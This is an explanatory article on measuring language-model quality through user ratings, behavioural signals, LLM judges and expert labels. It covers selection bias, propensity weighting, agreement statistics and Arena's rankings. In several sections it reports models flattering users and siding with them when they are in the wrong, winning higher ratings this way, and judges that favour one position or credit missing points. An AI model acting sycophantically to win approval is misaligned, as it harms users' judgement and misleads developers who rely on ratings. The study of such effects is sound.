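# User ratings, user behaviour and model-written explanations as evidence of language model quality

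## What a quality signal measures and how it can fail

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from vast amounts of text to write answers to questions and instructions. The companies that build these models need to know how good the answers are, both to choose between two versions of a model and to train it, since judgements of good and bad answers during training shape what the model will write. Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so developers rely on indirect evidence.

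Users supply two kinds. An explicit rating is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a star score or a vote between two answers. A behavioural signal is something the user does for another reason, such as copying the answer or leaving the page, which the developer reads as a sign of quality. (Users also write praise, complaints and corrections into their next message. This conversational feedback falls somewhere between the two.)

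A third source is the models themselves. A rationale is a model's explanation of its own answer or of its verdict on another answer. Developers often ask one language model, called an LLM judge, to score or compare the answers of others. *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the judge receives an answer and some criteria, sometimes with a reference answer, and returns a score or a ranking, often with its reasons. The fourth source is the expert label, a judgement by someone trained in the subject, usually following written criteria.

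### One answer, four signals

In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 222 questions of the kind patients ask, in late 2024, and physicians reviewed the 888 answers. One question was what to do about a constipated child. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chatbot model, advised plenty of fluids and suggested water or a little diluted fruit juice for the baby. The physician reviewing the answer objected that infants under six months should not have water, because it can upset the balance of salts in their blood. The study lists the infant's death as the worst possible outcome.

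Suppose the parent of a two-month-old receives this answer, which is short, kind and practical. The parent clicks thumbs-up, sends the text to a partner and never looks the matter up. When asked why water helps, the model generates a fluent explanation that fluids soften the stool, which is true in general but irrelevant to this baby. The rating is good, the behaviour suggests satisfaction, and the explanation is persuasive. Only the doctor's label is negative, and without it a developer would have no reason to review the conversation.

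The parent's approval is plausible. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 96 lay people medical answers without naming the source. Some came from doctors and some from GPT-3, a model now long out of date. Physicians had already sorted the GPT-3 answers by accuracy. The participants were only imagining themselves as patients, but they called 95% of the accurate AI answers valid and 87% of the inaccurate ones, a difference of only eight points. They called 81% of the doctors' answers valid, though the gap between that figure and the 87% for inaccurate AI answers is within chance.

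### Four meanings of quality

The parent's and the doctor's judgments are compatible. The parent was pleased, and the thumbs-up recorded that correctly. A developer can still misread it as a record of something else, because "quality" can mean at least four things: the user's satisfaction at the time; success at the task, which here is the baby's safe recovery; correctness, meaning that the statements are true and fit the case; or the user's longer-term interest, which for this parent includes learning when to call a doctor.

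Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, borrow a procedure from the social sciences for keeping such meanings apart. The evaluator narrows a broad concept to an explicit definition, builds an instrument to fit that definition, then takes measurements and checks them. A developer who adds a thumbs-up button and treats the results as a measure of quality has skipped the definition. Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, reviewed 71 health care studies in which people judged model answers. They found six main criteria (accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity, safety and consistency), but the definitions varied considerably from one specialist study to another.

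Correctness and task success can differ widely. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios and gave them to three models from 2024. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 members of the British public and assigned each of them either one of the models or whatever they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did worse than the people without one. Users left out symptoms, so the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. Even when a model did mention one, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. A doctor's grades of the models' solo answers would have been a good measure of correctness but a poor measure of task success.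 Newer models may ask better questions, but exam scores are not enough to establish that, because in this study the models' scores on licensing-exam questions bore little relation to how well people did when using them.

Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice, shows most clearly how satisfaction can differ from users' longer-term interests. In experiments for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and trusted the model more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those who discussed personal matters with a sycophantic model found the conversations more helpful than those who used a neutral one, but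 reported slightly less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

Data from a working product fit this pattern, with one exception. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge*, used a model to search more than 500,000 rated conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that the exchange might distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with moderate or severe signs had above-average thumbs-up rates, as did those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. But approval was well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, often voicing regret. The most likely explanation is that users give lower ratings for a harm only once they have noticed it. The data are observational, so they don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful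 answer.

Developers use ratings in training as well as in their charts. A reward model, or preference model, learns from human judgements to predict which answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores as the target when they train a chatbot. The reward model can learn the errors in the ratings, though not necessarily all of them. When Sharma and colleagues used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of answers that encouraged such dependence changed little.

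### Noise, bias and the worth of 100 labels

Suppose a developer chooses to measure correctness by estimating what share of a model's medical answers are correct. Noise and bias will both make the estimate inaccurate. Noise is random error, such as the effect of a rater's bad mood or a sample that happens to contain too many easy questions, and it averages out as the developer collects more judgements. Bias is error in a consistent direction, and collecting more judgements does not remove it. For example, if users tend to approve of confident answers, a million ratings will still favour those answers.

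The usual measure of total error is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between estimate and truth. For an average of *n* independent judgements it splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance / *n*

The variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely single judgements scatter. Only the second part shrinks as *n* grows.

If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and about half the answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the variance is 0.25. A hundred unbiased expert labels then have a mean squared error of 0.25/100 = 0.0025, which is a typical error of five percentage points. If user ratings are five points too high on average, their squared bias alone is 0.05² = 0.0025. Sampling noise raises the mean squared error to 0.00275 for a thousand ratings and 0.00250025 for a million. The error approaches 0.0025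 but stays above it, so no number of these ratings can be more accurate than the hundred labels.

The same calculation shows how many unbiased labels the ratings can be worth. With a variance of 0.25, any number of ratings with a ten-point bias is worth at most 25 unbiased labels, and a two-point bias raises that limit to 625. Cheap ratings can therefore give a more accurate estimate when the bias is small or there are very few labels. For example, 50 labels have an error of 0.005, which is larger than the error of the thousand biased ratings. The size of the bias can't be determined from the ratings alone. Measuring it requires some trusted labels, which statistical methods can then use to correct the remaining ratings.

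Developers often only want to know which of two models is better, and bias can do less damage here. If model A is right 60% of the time and model B 55%, and users overrate both by five points, A still leads by 65 to 60. But a bias that favours one model's style can change the ranking. If B's warmer tone adds another eight points to its score, B leads by 68 to 65. An A/B test, which gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares the results, does not remove this problem, because random assignment makes the two groups of users alike but does not correct for a preference they share for one version's style.

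A judge that applies the same rules to two models may still favour the weaker one. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers for required points. It gave credit for 10.4% of the points that were missing and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. At those rates, a model that covers 80% of the points would score 82%, and one that covers 50% would score 55%. The true gap of 30 percentage points shrinks to 27 because the weaker model omits more points and so receives more undeserved credit.

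### Reliability, validity and agreement

Reliability is how much repeated or independent judgements of the same thing agree. Validity is how well a measure tracks the quality it is meant to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies a similar definition of validity to tests of AI systems. Chehbouni and colleagues explain that random error lowers reliability and systematic error lowers validity. Validity always depends on what the measure is used for. The parent's thumbs-up, for example, is a valid measure of satisfaction but a poor measure of correctness. Wallach and colleagues add that a measure that works in one setting needs to be checked again in a new one.

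Reliability is much the easier of the two to report, since it requires no knowledge of the right answer. The simplest report is the percentage of cases on which two raters agree, and it can flatter them badly. Take two doctors who each judge the same 100 answers:

| | Doctor B: acceptable | Doctor B: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A: acceptable | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| Doctor A: wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
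| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 88 answers. But each doctor accepts 90% of everything, so two people who accepted answers at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters fill:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The low figure is consistent with the table, where Doctor B marked wrong only four of the ten answers that Doctor A marked wrong. If each doctor had accepted half the answers, the same 88% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.76. Kappas from different sets of answers are therefore hard to compare.

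Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters, to graded scales such as one to five stars, and to data with gaps. It compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance, and also has a maximum of 1. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, is used for numerical scores. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or random error. *BenGER* (2026), a test of models on problems in German law, reports an ICC of 0.84 for its pool of human reviewers. This version of the ICC describes the panel's average score, and averaging raises the ICC considerably. For example, if the single-rater ICC is only 0.51, the average of five raters has an ICC of 0.84.

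None of these numbers measures whether the raters are right. Two lay raters who accept every confident answer and reject every hesitant one would agree perfectly, with a kappa of 1 on a set with 50 of each. If confidence is unrelated to correctness in that set, they would be right half the time.

LLM judges come close to this in practice. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed judges the same pairs of answers repeatedly and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs. Yet it repeatedly favoured one position, and its choices were 19 points away from the even split that an impartial judge would show.

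Different LLM judges can also share a mistake. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner* (2026) compared three LLM judges with three human annotators on European human rights cases. When scoring how comprehensive the legal reasoning was, the judges agreed with each other more than the humans did (alpha of 0.41 against 0.09), but each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score (0.16 to 0.33). The study concludes that the judges follow a pattern common to models rather than human judgement. That may be so, but the humans agreed so little that even a judge that tracked their common view perfectly would correlate with their average score at only about 0.5.

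A reliability figure may describe the answers being rated rather than the rater. Zhu computed a standard coefficient of internal consistency and got 0.522 from the judge's verdicts and 0.523 from error-free verdicts. In simulations that held the judge's error rate fixed, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers differed from one another.

Expert labels need the same scrutiny, beyond checking how often experts agree. *All that Glitters* (Hardy, 2025) studied ratings of classroom teaching and found that standard statistics could hide poor expert labels and make models trained on them look better than human raters. Experts can also be biased. When Shekar and colleagues let three physicians see which medical answers came from AI, the physicians rated those answers lower than doctors' answers for accuracy and completeness. Six other physicians, who did not know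 the source, found no significant difference. Because the two groups were made up of different people, knowing the source may not fully explain the different results.

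## Who leaves a rating, and when

Most answers never receive a rating. To leave one, a user must notice the answer, form a view of it and care enough to press the button, and people drop out at each step. Someone who skims a long reply may miss the part that is wrong. A parent who doesn't know whether babies can drink water can't judge the advice on it. A programmer whose code now works usually goes back to work without rating the answer. The ratings that do arrive are therefore distorted by selection, which means that rated answers differ from unrated ones.

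Some users don't know they can rate responses. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023, most of whom had used its feedback features. Among the 78 who had not, 34.6% were unaware of the option and 26.9% lacked the time or interest. The respondents do not represent all ChatGPT users, and more people may know about the feedback features today.

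### Where the 1 to 3 percent figure comes from

Writers on chatbot feedback often state that only 1% to 3% of users leave ratings. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) give this figure in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* and cite *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models from users' complaints. Wang and colleagues did not measure the rate, and their only nearby citation, for the remark that most users are passive, is a 2024 blog post by Tuomas Lounamaa of Nebuly, a company that helps businesses collect feedback on their language models. The listing for a later Nebuly talk, AI Accelerator Institute's *How to build your own LLM user feedback loop with Nebuly* (2025), puts the share below 1%. The unit also changes in tianpan.co's blog post *Why Your Thumbs-Down Data Is Lying to You* (2026), which applies the 1% to 3% to "total interactions" and in the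 next sentence refers to conversations. The figure is best treated as a rule of thumb of uncertain origin.

Direct measurements mostly count rated answers or rated conversations, and the rate depends on which is counted. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) analysed nine weeks of logs from a coding assistant that Google uses internally. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%), and those ratings fell in about 120 of 6,300 conversations (2%). The share of developers who rated anything could be as high as a third, because each of those 120 conversations could belong to a different developer.

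Four other products allow a comparison. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (Haddad, Bareket and colleagues, 2026) covers Asta, a research assistant from the Allen Institute for AI. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) covers a public tool that comments on research papers, and *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026) covers grammar comments for learners of English. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes an early public chatbot from Meta.

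| Product | Unit counted | Share with a rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's coding assistant | turns | about 0.6% | Nam and colleagues |
| Google's coding assistant | conversations | about 2% | Nam and colleagues |
| Asta | reports | under 2% | Haddad and colleagues |
| Paper-review tool | comments shown | 2.5% | *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* |
| Grammar comments | comments viewed | about 3% | *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* |
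| BlenderBot 3 | turns | about 7% | *BlenderBot 3* |

In several recent products, roughly 1% to 3% of answers or conversations get a rating. These rates don't measure the share of users who ever rate, which could be much higher.

### Which users, tasks and moments

A minority of users can supply most of the ratings. In the grammar study, 259 students gave 588 ratings, 400 of which came from 71 students. Nearly half of all students in the study never opened the grammar tab, so their opinion of the comments is missing.

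Experience is also weakly linked to giving feedback. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to have used the thumbs, and people who had worked with AI tools before were more likely to have written comments. There is even less evidence about language. Most respondents reported no barriers to using ChatGPT or giving feedback, but those who did most often mentioned language and poor internet connections. The survey probably understates the language problem, because one of its main recruitment channels accepted only people fluent in English.

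Differences between tasks may be much larger. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system in which selection differed by a factor of more than 28 between types of interaction. The raw approval rate was 34%, and the corrected estimate was 83%. These numbers come from an earlier disclosure that Morandi co-wrote, and the 83% figure depends on a correction method, so they illustrate how bad the problem could be more than how bad it usually is.

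The rating rate can change when the model changes, even if the buttons stay the same. In the grammar study, students rated between 2.65% and 3.46% of the comments they viewed, depending on which of three systems generated them. The mix of raters can also change over time. Sharma and colleagues found that signs of potentially harmful influence became more common in rated Claude conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but they could not tell how much of the rise came from changes in the conversations or in who was leaving feedback.

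### Two equal models with unequal approval

The most troublesome influence on who rates is satisfaction itself. Let *q* be the share of users who are satisfied, *r*₊ the share of satisfied users who rate, and *r*₋ the share of dissatisfied users who rate. If everyone who rates does so honestly, then:

observed approval = *q* · *r*₊ / (*q* · *r*₊ + (1 − *q*) · *r*₋)

Suppose two models each have 10,000 users and satisfy 80% of them. Dissatisfied users of either model leave a rating 4% of the time. Satisfied users leave one 1% of the time with the first model and 2% with the second, perhaps because the second ends its answers with a friendly question.

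| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Thumbs-up | 80 | 160 |
| Dissatisfied users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Thumbs-down | 80 | 80 |
| Observed approval | 50% | 67% |

Both approval figures are too low, and the 17-point gap between the models comes entirely from which users left ratings. Giving each model a million users would not change these percentages. Even a worse model, one that satisfied only 75% of its users, would show 60% approval if it had the second model's rating rates, ten points more than the first model.

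Approval can also come out too high, if satisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. Raw approval was 92% for the grammar comments and 59% for the paper-review tool, and Sharma and colleagues report 76% for 42,857 ratings of Claude from October 2024. Readers can't tell from any of these percentages alone whether it is too high or too low. Morandi and Viswanathan assume that unhappy users are more likely to leave a rating. In film recommendation the pattern is usually the reverse, because people mostly watch and rate films they expect to like.

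### Weighting the ratings

Statisticians call data "missing not at random" when the chance of seeing a value depends on the value itself, even after accounting for everything else known about the case. Other gaps are easier to correct for. If daily users rate more often than occasional ones, but satisfied and dissatisfied people within each group rate equally often, the developer can calculate approval for each group and average the results, weighted by the groups' true sizes. This correction fails in the example of the two models because satisfaction changes the chance of a rating within any group.

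Inverse propensity weighting can deal with this in principle. A propensity is the probability that a case receives a rating, and each rating counts for one divided by its propensity. The method comes from survey statistics. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, set it out for recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or songs, where users also choose what to rate. For the share of satisfied users it becomes:

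estimated satisfaction = (1 / number of users) × sum of (1 / propensity) over all thumbs-up

Each thumbs-up for the first model has a propensity of 0.01, so it counts as 100 users. The 80 thumbs-ups therefore represent 8,000 satisfied users out of 10,000, or 80%. Each thumbs-up for the second model has a propensity of 0.02, so it counts as 50 users, and 160 of them also represent 8,000 satisfied users. The method works because a person with a 1% chance of rating counts as 100 people one time in a hundred and as zero otherwise, which averages to one person.

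Weighting also makes the estimate noisier. If ten more people happened to click thumbs-up for the first model, its estimate would jump by ten points. Chance alone gives that estimate a typical error of about nine points. Schnabel and colleagues also describe a variant that divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of users. The 80 thumbs-down have a weight of 25 each and stand for 2,000 people, so the estimate is 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), still 80%. The variant adds a small bias, but in this example it reduces the typical error to about 2.5 points.

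Weighting also requires every case to have some chance of a rating, so it cannot make up for missing ratings from users who don't know the button exists. It doesn't correct mistaken ratings either. When crowdworkers reviewed ratings of BlenderBot 3, they disagreed with 30% of the likes and 21% of the dislikes.

### Why the propensities are hard to learn

The developer in the example does not know that satisfied users rate 1% of the time. The logs for the first model contain only two useful numbers, 80 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down among 10,000 users, and there are three unknowns. All of the following fit the logs perfectly:

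| Satisfied users | Their rating rate | Dissatisfied users' rating rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 4% |
| 50% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 4% | 1% |

Collecting more ratings would make the two counts more precise but wouldn't help the developer choose a row. Using propensities measured on another model is also risky. If the developer measured 1% and 4% on the first model and applied them to the second, the variant that divides by the sum of the weights would estimate the second model's satisfaction at 89%.

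Schnabel and colleagues show what would settle the matter. By Bayes' rule, the propensity of a satisfied user is:

(share of ratings that are positive × overall rating rate) / share of users who are satisfied

For the first model this is 0.5 × 0.016 / 0.8 = 0.01, the correct value. But the denominator is the number the developer wants to know. Estimating it requires a small sample of judgements on cases chosen at random rather than by users. Schnabel and colleagues had such a sample from Yahoo's music service, where 5,400 users had each rated ten randomly chosen songs. They used 5% of those ratings to calculate weights for more than 300,000 ratings of songs that users had picked themselves. The weighting cut the mean squared error of their predictions from 1.89 to 0.99 on the five-point scale.

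If the developer wants only one overall satisfaction figure, the random sample is enough and weighting is unnecessary. Weighting is more useful for questions the sample is too small to answer, such as how satisfaction differs among a hundred topics, provided the propensities are similar across those topics. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) points out that random ratings are scarce because they are expensive. Later recommender methods use the few random ratings available to correct propensities learned from the larger, biased set.

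A developer can also estimate how likely a user is to leave a rating from known features of users and tasks, without a random sample. This assumes that satisfaction doesn't affect whether users leave a rating once those features are accounted for, but that assumption is in doubt.

Morandi and Viswanathan tried to replace the random sample with assumptions about typical rating rates. They took answers that GPT-4 had already scored, counted 62.5% of them as good, and simulated users who rated bad answers up to ten times as readily as good ones. Raw approval was 26%. Weighting by topic raised the estimate to only 38%, because the bias was also present within topics. For their preferred method, they assumed that about 7% of satisfied users leave a rating and that dissatisfied users are about two and a half times as likely to, with wide margins around both figures. This gave an estimate of 55%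 and a range of 38% to 72%, which includes the true figure of 62.5%.

The test favoured the method, because Morandi and Viswanathan had calibrated the 7% on the same simulator. When they removed the simulated users' tendency to complain more than praise, the method was off by 12.5 points and the raw average by only 2.5. For a real product, they suggest assuming that about half of users are satisfied, then doubling the share of interactions with a thumbs-up to estimate how often satisfied users leave a rating. This calculation returns the starting guess. The first model has a thumbs-up from 0.8% of its users, which doubles to 1.6%, and 0.8 / 1.6 is 50%. For the second model, 1.6% doubles to 3.2%, which again gives 50%. The margins around the guess allow other answers, but the ratings offer little basis for choosing among them. They sensibly recommend checking the result against a small set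 of interactions that people have judged.

### Asking at random

A better remedy is for the developer to pick a small random sample of answers and ask the user a single question after each one, such as whether the answer helped. Users then don't have to find the rating button or feel strongly enough to look for it. The random timing also spreads the ratings over the whole conversation.

The sample can be small. If about 80% of users are satisfied, 400 independent replies give a typical sampling error of two percentage points. At a reply rate of 40%, that takes 1,000 prompts, a tiny fraction of a large chatbot's traffic. A small sample matters because prompts interrupt users. Liu, Zhang and Choi warn in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that asking for feedback can be disruptive, and Chang and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that frequent requests can lower satisfaction. A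 developer who needs separate figures for many topics or languages has to interrupt far more people.

Random prompts reduce selection but don't eliminate it, because people still choose whether to reply. *From customer survey feedback to software improvements* (2025) notes that a request brings in some users who would never have clicked a button and annoys others, which creates its own bias. If 1,000 prompts bring 400 replies and 300 of those are positive, approval among the replies is 75%. Satisfaction among everyone prompted could be anywhere from 30%, if everyone who didn't reply was unhappy, to 90%, if they were all pleased. The same calculation for the first model's ordinary thumbs ratings gives a range of 0.8% to 99.2%.

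The width of that range is the share of people who did not reply, so raising the reply rate narrows it. High rates are possible in small studies. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports 96 ratings for 111 conversations in a trial that asked participants to rate each completed analysis. Those participants were specialists who had agreed to take part, however, and the operators of a public chatbot can't expect the same cooperation.

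Following up the people who stayed silent is a cheaper way to narrow the range. Suppose the developer contacts a random 100 of the 600 users who ignored the prompt, offers a small payment, and gets 90 replies, 75 of them positive. Satisfaction among those 90 is 83%. Weighting the two groups by size gives 0.4 × 75% + 0.6 × 83%, or 80%, so the original figure was five points too low. Depending on how the ten people who are still silent would have answered, the estimate could be anywhere from 75% to 81%, before allowing for a sampling error of about three points. Following up takes money and time, and the developer has to keep a way of contacting users. People asked two days later may also judge the answer differently because they have since found out whether the advice worked, which would make the two groups' ratings less comparable.

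The question should be short and have fixed choices. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two surveys of software users and found that few people wrote comments, and that many who gave high scores still wrote negative comments. This is likely because people mention problems in the hope that someone will fix them. Comments are therefore useful for finding faults, but they are a poor way to estimate how many users are satisfied.

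When developers replace a permanent rating button with random requests for a rating, the approval rate will probably change immediately, even if the model has not changed. Running both methods on the same model for a few weeks shows how large the difference is, so that nobody mistakes it for an improvement in the model.

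## What sways a rating or a vote

Even if every user rated every answer, the ratings would depend on the quality of the answers and also on what users expected of the model, whether it took their side, and how it worded and laid out its answers. Experiments can separate these influences from quality by changing one and keeping everything else the same.

### What users expect

In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) gave each of 162 American crowdworkers one of six models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Participants first saw a web page that named a model and showed scores for its reasoning, speed and creativity. The page was accurate for a third of them. Another third read about a better model than the one they would use, such as GPT-5 when they would get GPT-3.5, and the rest read about a worse one.

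Participants then worked with the model on three tasks: recreating an image, writing a message to apply for a sales job, and inventing funny acronyms. They filled in two questionnaires about the model before the tasks and again afterwards. The average ratings before use were:

| What the page described | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| A better model (oversold) | 4.21 | 5.46 |
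| The actual model (matched) | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| A worse model (undersold) | 3.96 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. After the tasks, the oversold group lowered its ratings and the undersold group raised them. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but did not close, though they don't give the size of the remaining gap in the main text.

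GPT-5, one of the six models, scored the finished work. People with better models produced better work, by 0.44 standard deviations for each step up in the model's rank. The web page had no detectable effect on quality (the estimated 0.14 per step could be due to chance), but it did change how people worked. On the acronym task, the oversold group submitted text about twice as close to the model's own wording as the undersold group did.

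The study then looked at what predicted changes in participants' opinions of the model. Each number below is the change in opinion, in standard deviations, that goes with a rise of one standard deviation in the predictor:

| Predictor | Change in usefulness rating | Change in intelligence rating |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the finished work | −0.01 | 0.11 |
| Whether the model met expectations | 0.47 | 0.50 |
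| Gain in the user's own confidence | 0.47 | 0.36 |

Neither figure for quality differs significantly from zero, but this is weaker evidence that quality has no effect than it seems. The judge's scores correlated with human raters' scores at only 0.30, about as weakly as the human raters' scores correlated with one another. For work done with the GPT models, the correlation was 0.18. Noise in a predictor pulls its coefficient towards zero. With 162 participants, a coefficient of 0.11 is also compatible with true values from about −0.05 to 0.26. The figures for expectations are high partly because people who find a model better than expected will naturally raise their opinion of it.

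Morabito and colleagues studied only a single session, so the gap may fade over weeks of use. They also did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call values below 0.05 significant. A simple correction for the two questionnaires would lower that threshold to 0.025. The gap in intelligence (p = 0.0009) would still be significant, but the gap in usefulness (p = 0.029) would not.

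The paper is also inconsistent about whether the first questionnaires came before or after the web page. Its description of the procedure puts them before, in which case the page could not have caused the gap, but the rest of the paper puts them after. The description is probably a mistake, because chance would rarely produce so large a gap in perceived intelligence between random groups.

Users' ratings inside a product can be influenced by knowing which model they are using. A launch campaign could raise approval even if the answers had not improved. An A/B test avoids this problem if both groups see the same model name.

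### Whether the model takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, published in *Science* in March 2026, measured how often models side with users and how users respond. Across 11 models, including GPT-4o, the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

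Another test used 6,560 statements describing deception, illegal acts or other harm. Counting only answers that explicitly approved or disapproved, the models endorsed 47% of the statements. The median model gave about 1,400 such answers.

Three experiments with 2,405 American participants then compared sycophantic replies, which approved of what the user had done, with replies that disapproved. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale:

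| Experiment | Belief of being in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Rated quality of the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dilemma, varying the reply's warmth | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 |
| Imagined dilemma, varying the stated source | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. When they wrote to the other person in the dilemma, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

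The experiments had no neutral reply, because participants tended to read attempts at neutrality as approval. The difference in ratings may therefore come from dislike of criticism as much as from enjoyment of praise. Either way, the more agreeable model gains an advantage when a developer compares two models by their ratings. Training on such ratings can make a model more sycophantic, as OpenAI found with a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025.

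The experiment that varied the stated source also gives evidence about expectations. An AI system wrote every reply, but the researchers told some participants that a person had. Those participants rated the quality of the same text about 0.64 points higher, a difference not much smaller than the effect of sycophancy in the same experiment. Participants who believed that the advice came from an AI system trusted it less, but it swayed their view of the conflict just as much.

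### Blind votes

Hiding a model's name should remove much of the influence of its reputation. Arena, a public website formerly called Chatbot Arena, therefore answers a visitor's question with responses from two unnamed models. The site reveals the names only after the visitor votes for one response or declares a tie. Visitors can also choose two models by name, but Arena does not count those votes in its public ranking.

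Morabito and colleagues' experiment doesn't support their claim that public leaderboard data also measure "expectation management at least as much as the model itself". Participants saw a name and a description and rated one model, whereas Arena voters compare two models without seeing their names. The researchers note that expectations could still affect a vote if voters recognise a model by its writing style, but they did not test whether voters can.

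Some of Arena's own data are consistent with users recognising models. Since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of its chats with a single model into contests between two randomly chosen models. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, a model had an advantage in these contests if it came from the same organisation as the model that wrote the earlier messages. Users may have recognised a familiar style, or the model may have continued more smoothly from text like its own.

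Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves to rank players in games and sports. Each model has a strength, *a* for model A and *b* for model B:

logit P(A beats B) = *a* − *b*

The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds, P / (1 − P). Two models of equal strength have even odds of winning. A win over a strong model counts for more than a win over a weak one. The formula can also rank two models that have never been compared directly, if they share opponents or are linked through a longer chain of contests.

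Arena puts the strengths on a scale where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, so one unit of strength is about 174 points. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese weekly report on the rankings, lists the top four models in mid-November 2026 at 1526, 1522, 1511 and 1507. At those scores, the first model would be expected to win only 50.6% of votes against the second and 52.7% against the fourth.

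### Style and substance

With gaps this small, a modest preference for one way of writing can reorder the ranking. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style to the formula:

logit P(A beats B) = *a* − *b* + *g* × (style difference)

The coefficient *g* measures how strongly voters favour a feature such as length. Suppose models A and B are equally strong, so *a* − *b* is zero, and *g* is 0.3. If A's answer has one more unit of that feature than B's, the logit is 0.3 and the odds that A wins are e^0.3, or 1.35 to 1. A then wins 1.35 / 2.35 = 57% of the votes.

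If A had this advantage in every contest and the formula had no style term, A would appear 0.3 units stronger, or 52 points on Arena's scale. That is more than the 44 points that separated the first model from the 28th in the November ranking.

Li and colleagues controlled for length and for the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. They divided the difference in length by the combined length of the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) comes to 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40. The regression can estimate the effect of length because each model's answers vary in length. If models win more often when their answers are longer than their opponents', the regression attributes part of those wins to length.

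Response length had by far the largest effect. Once the regression controlled for style, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially.

However, style can be part of quality. A longer answer may explain a step that a shorter one skips, and headings help readers find what they need. If voters prefer a model because it is more thorough, the regression may attribute that preference to length and score the model too low. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and more accurate.

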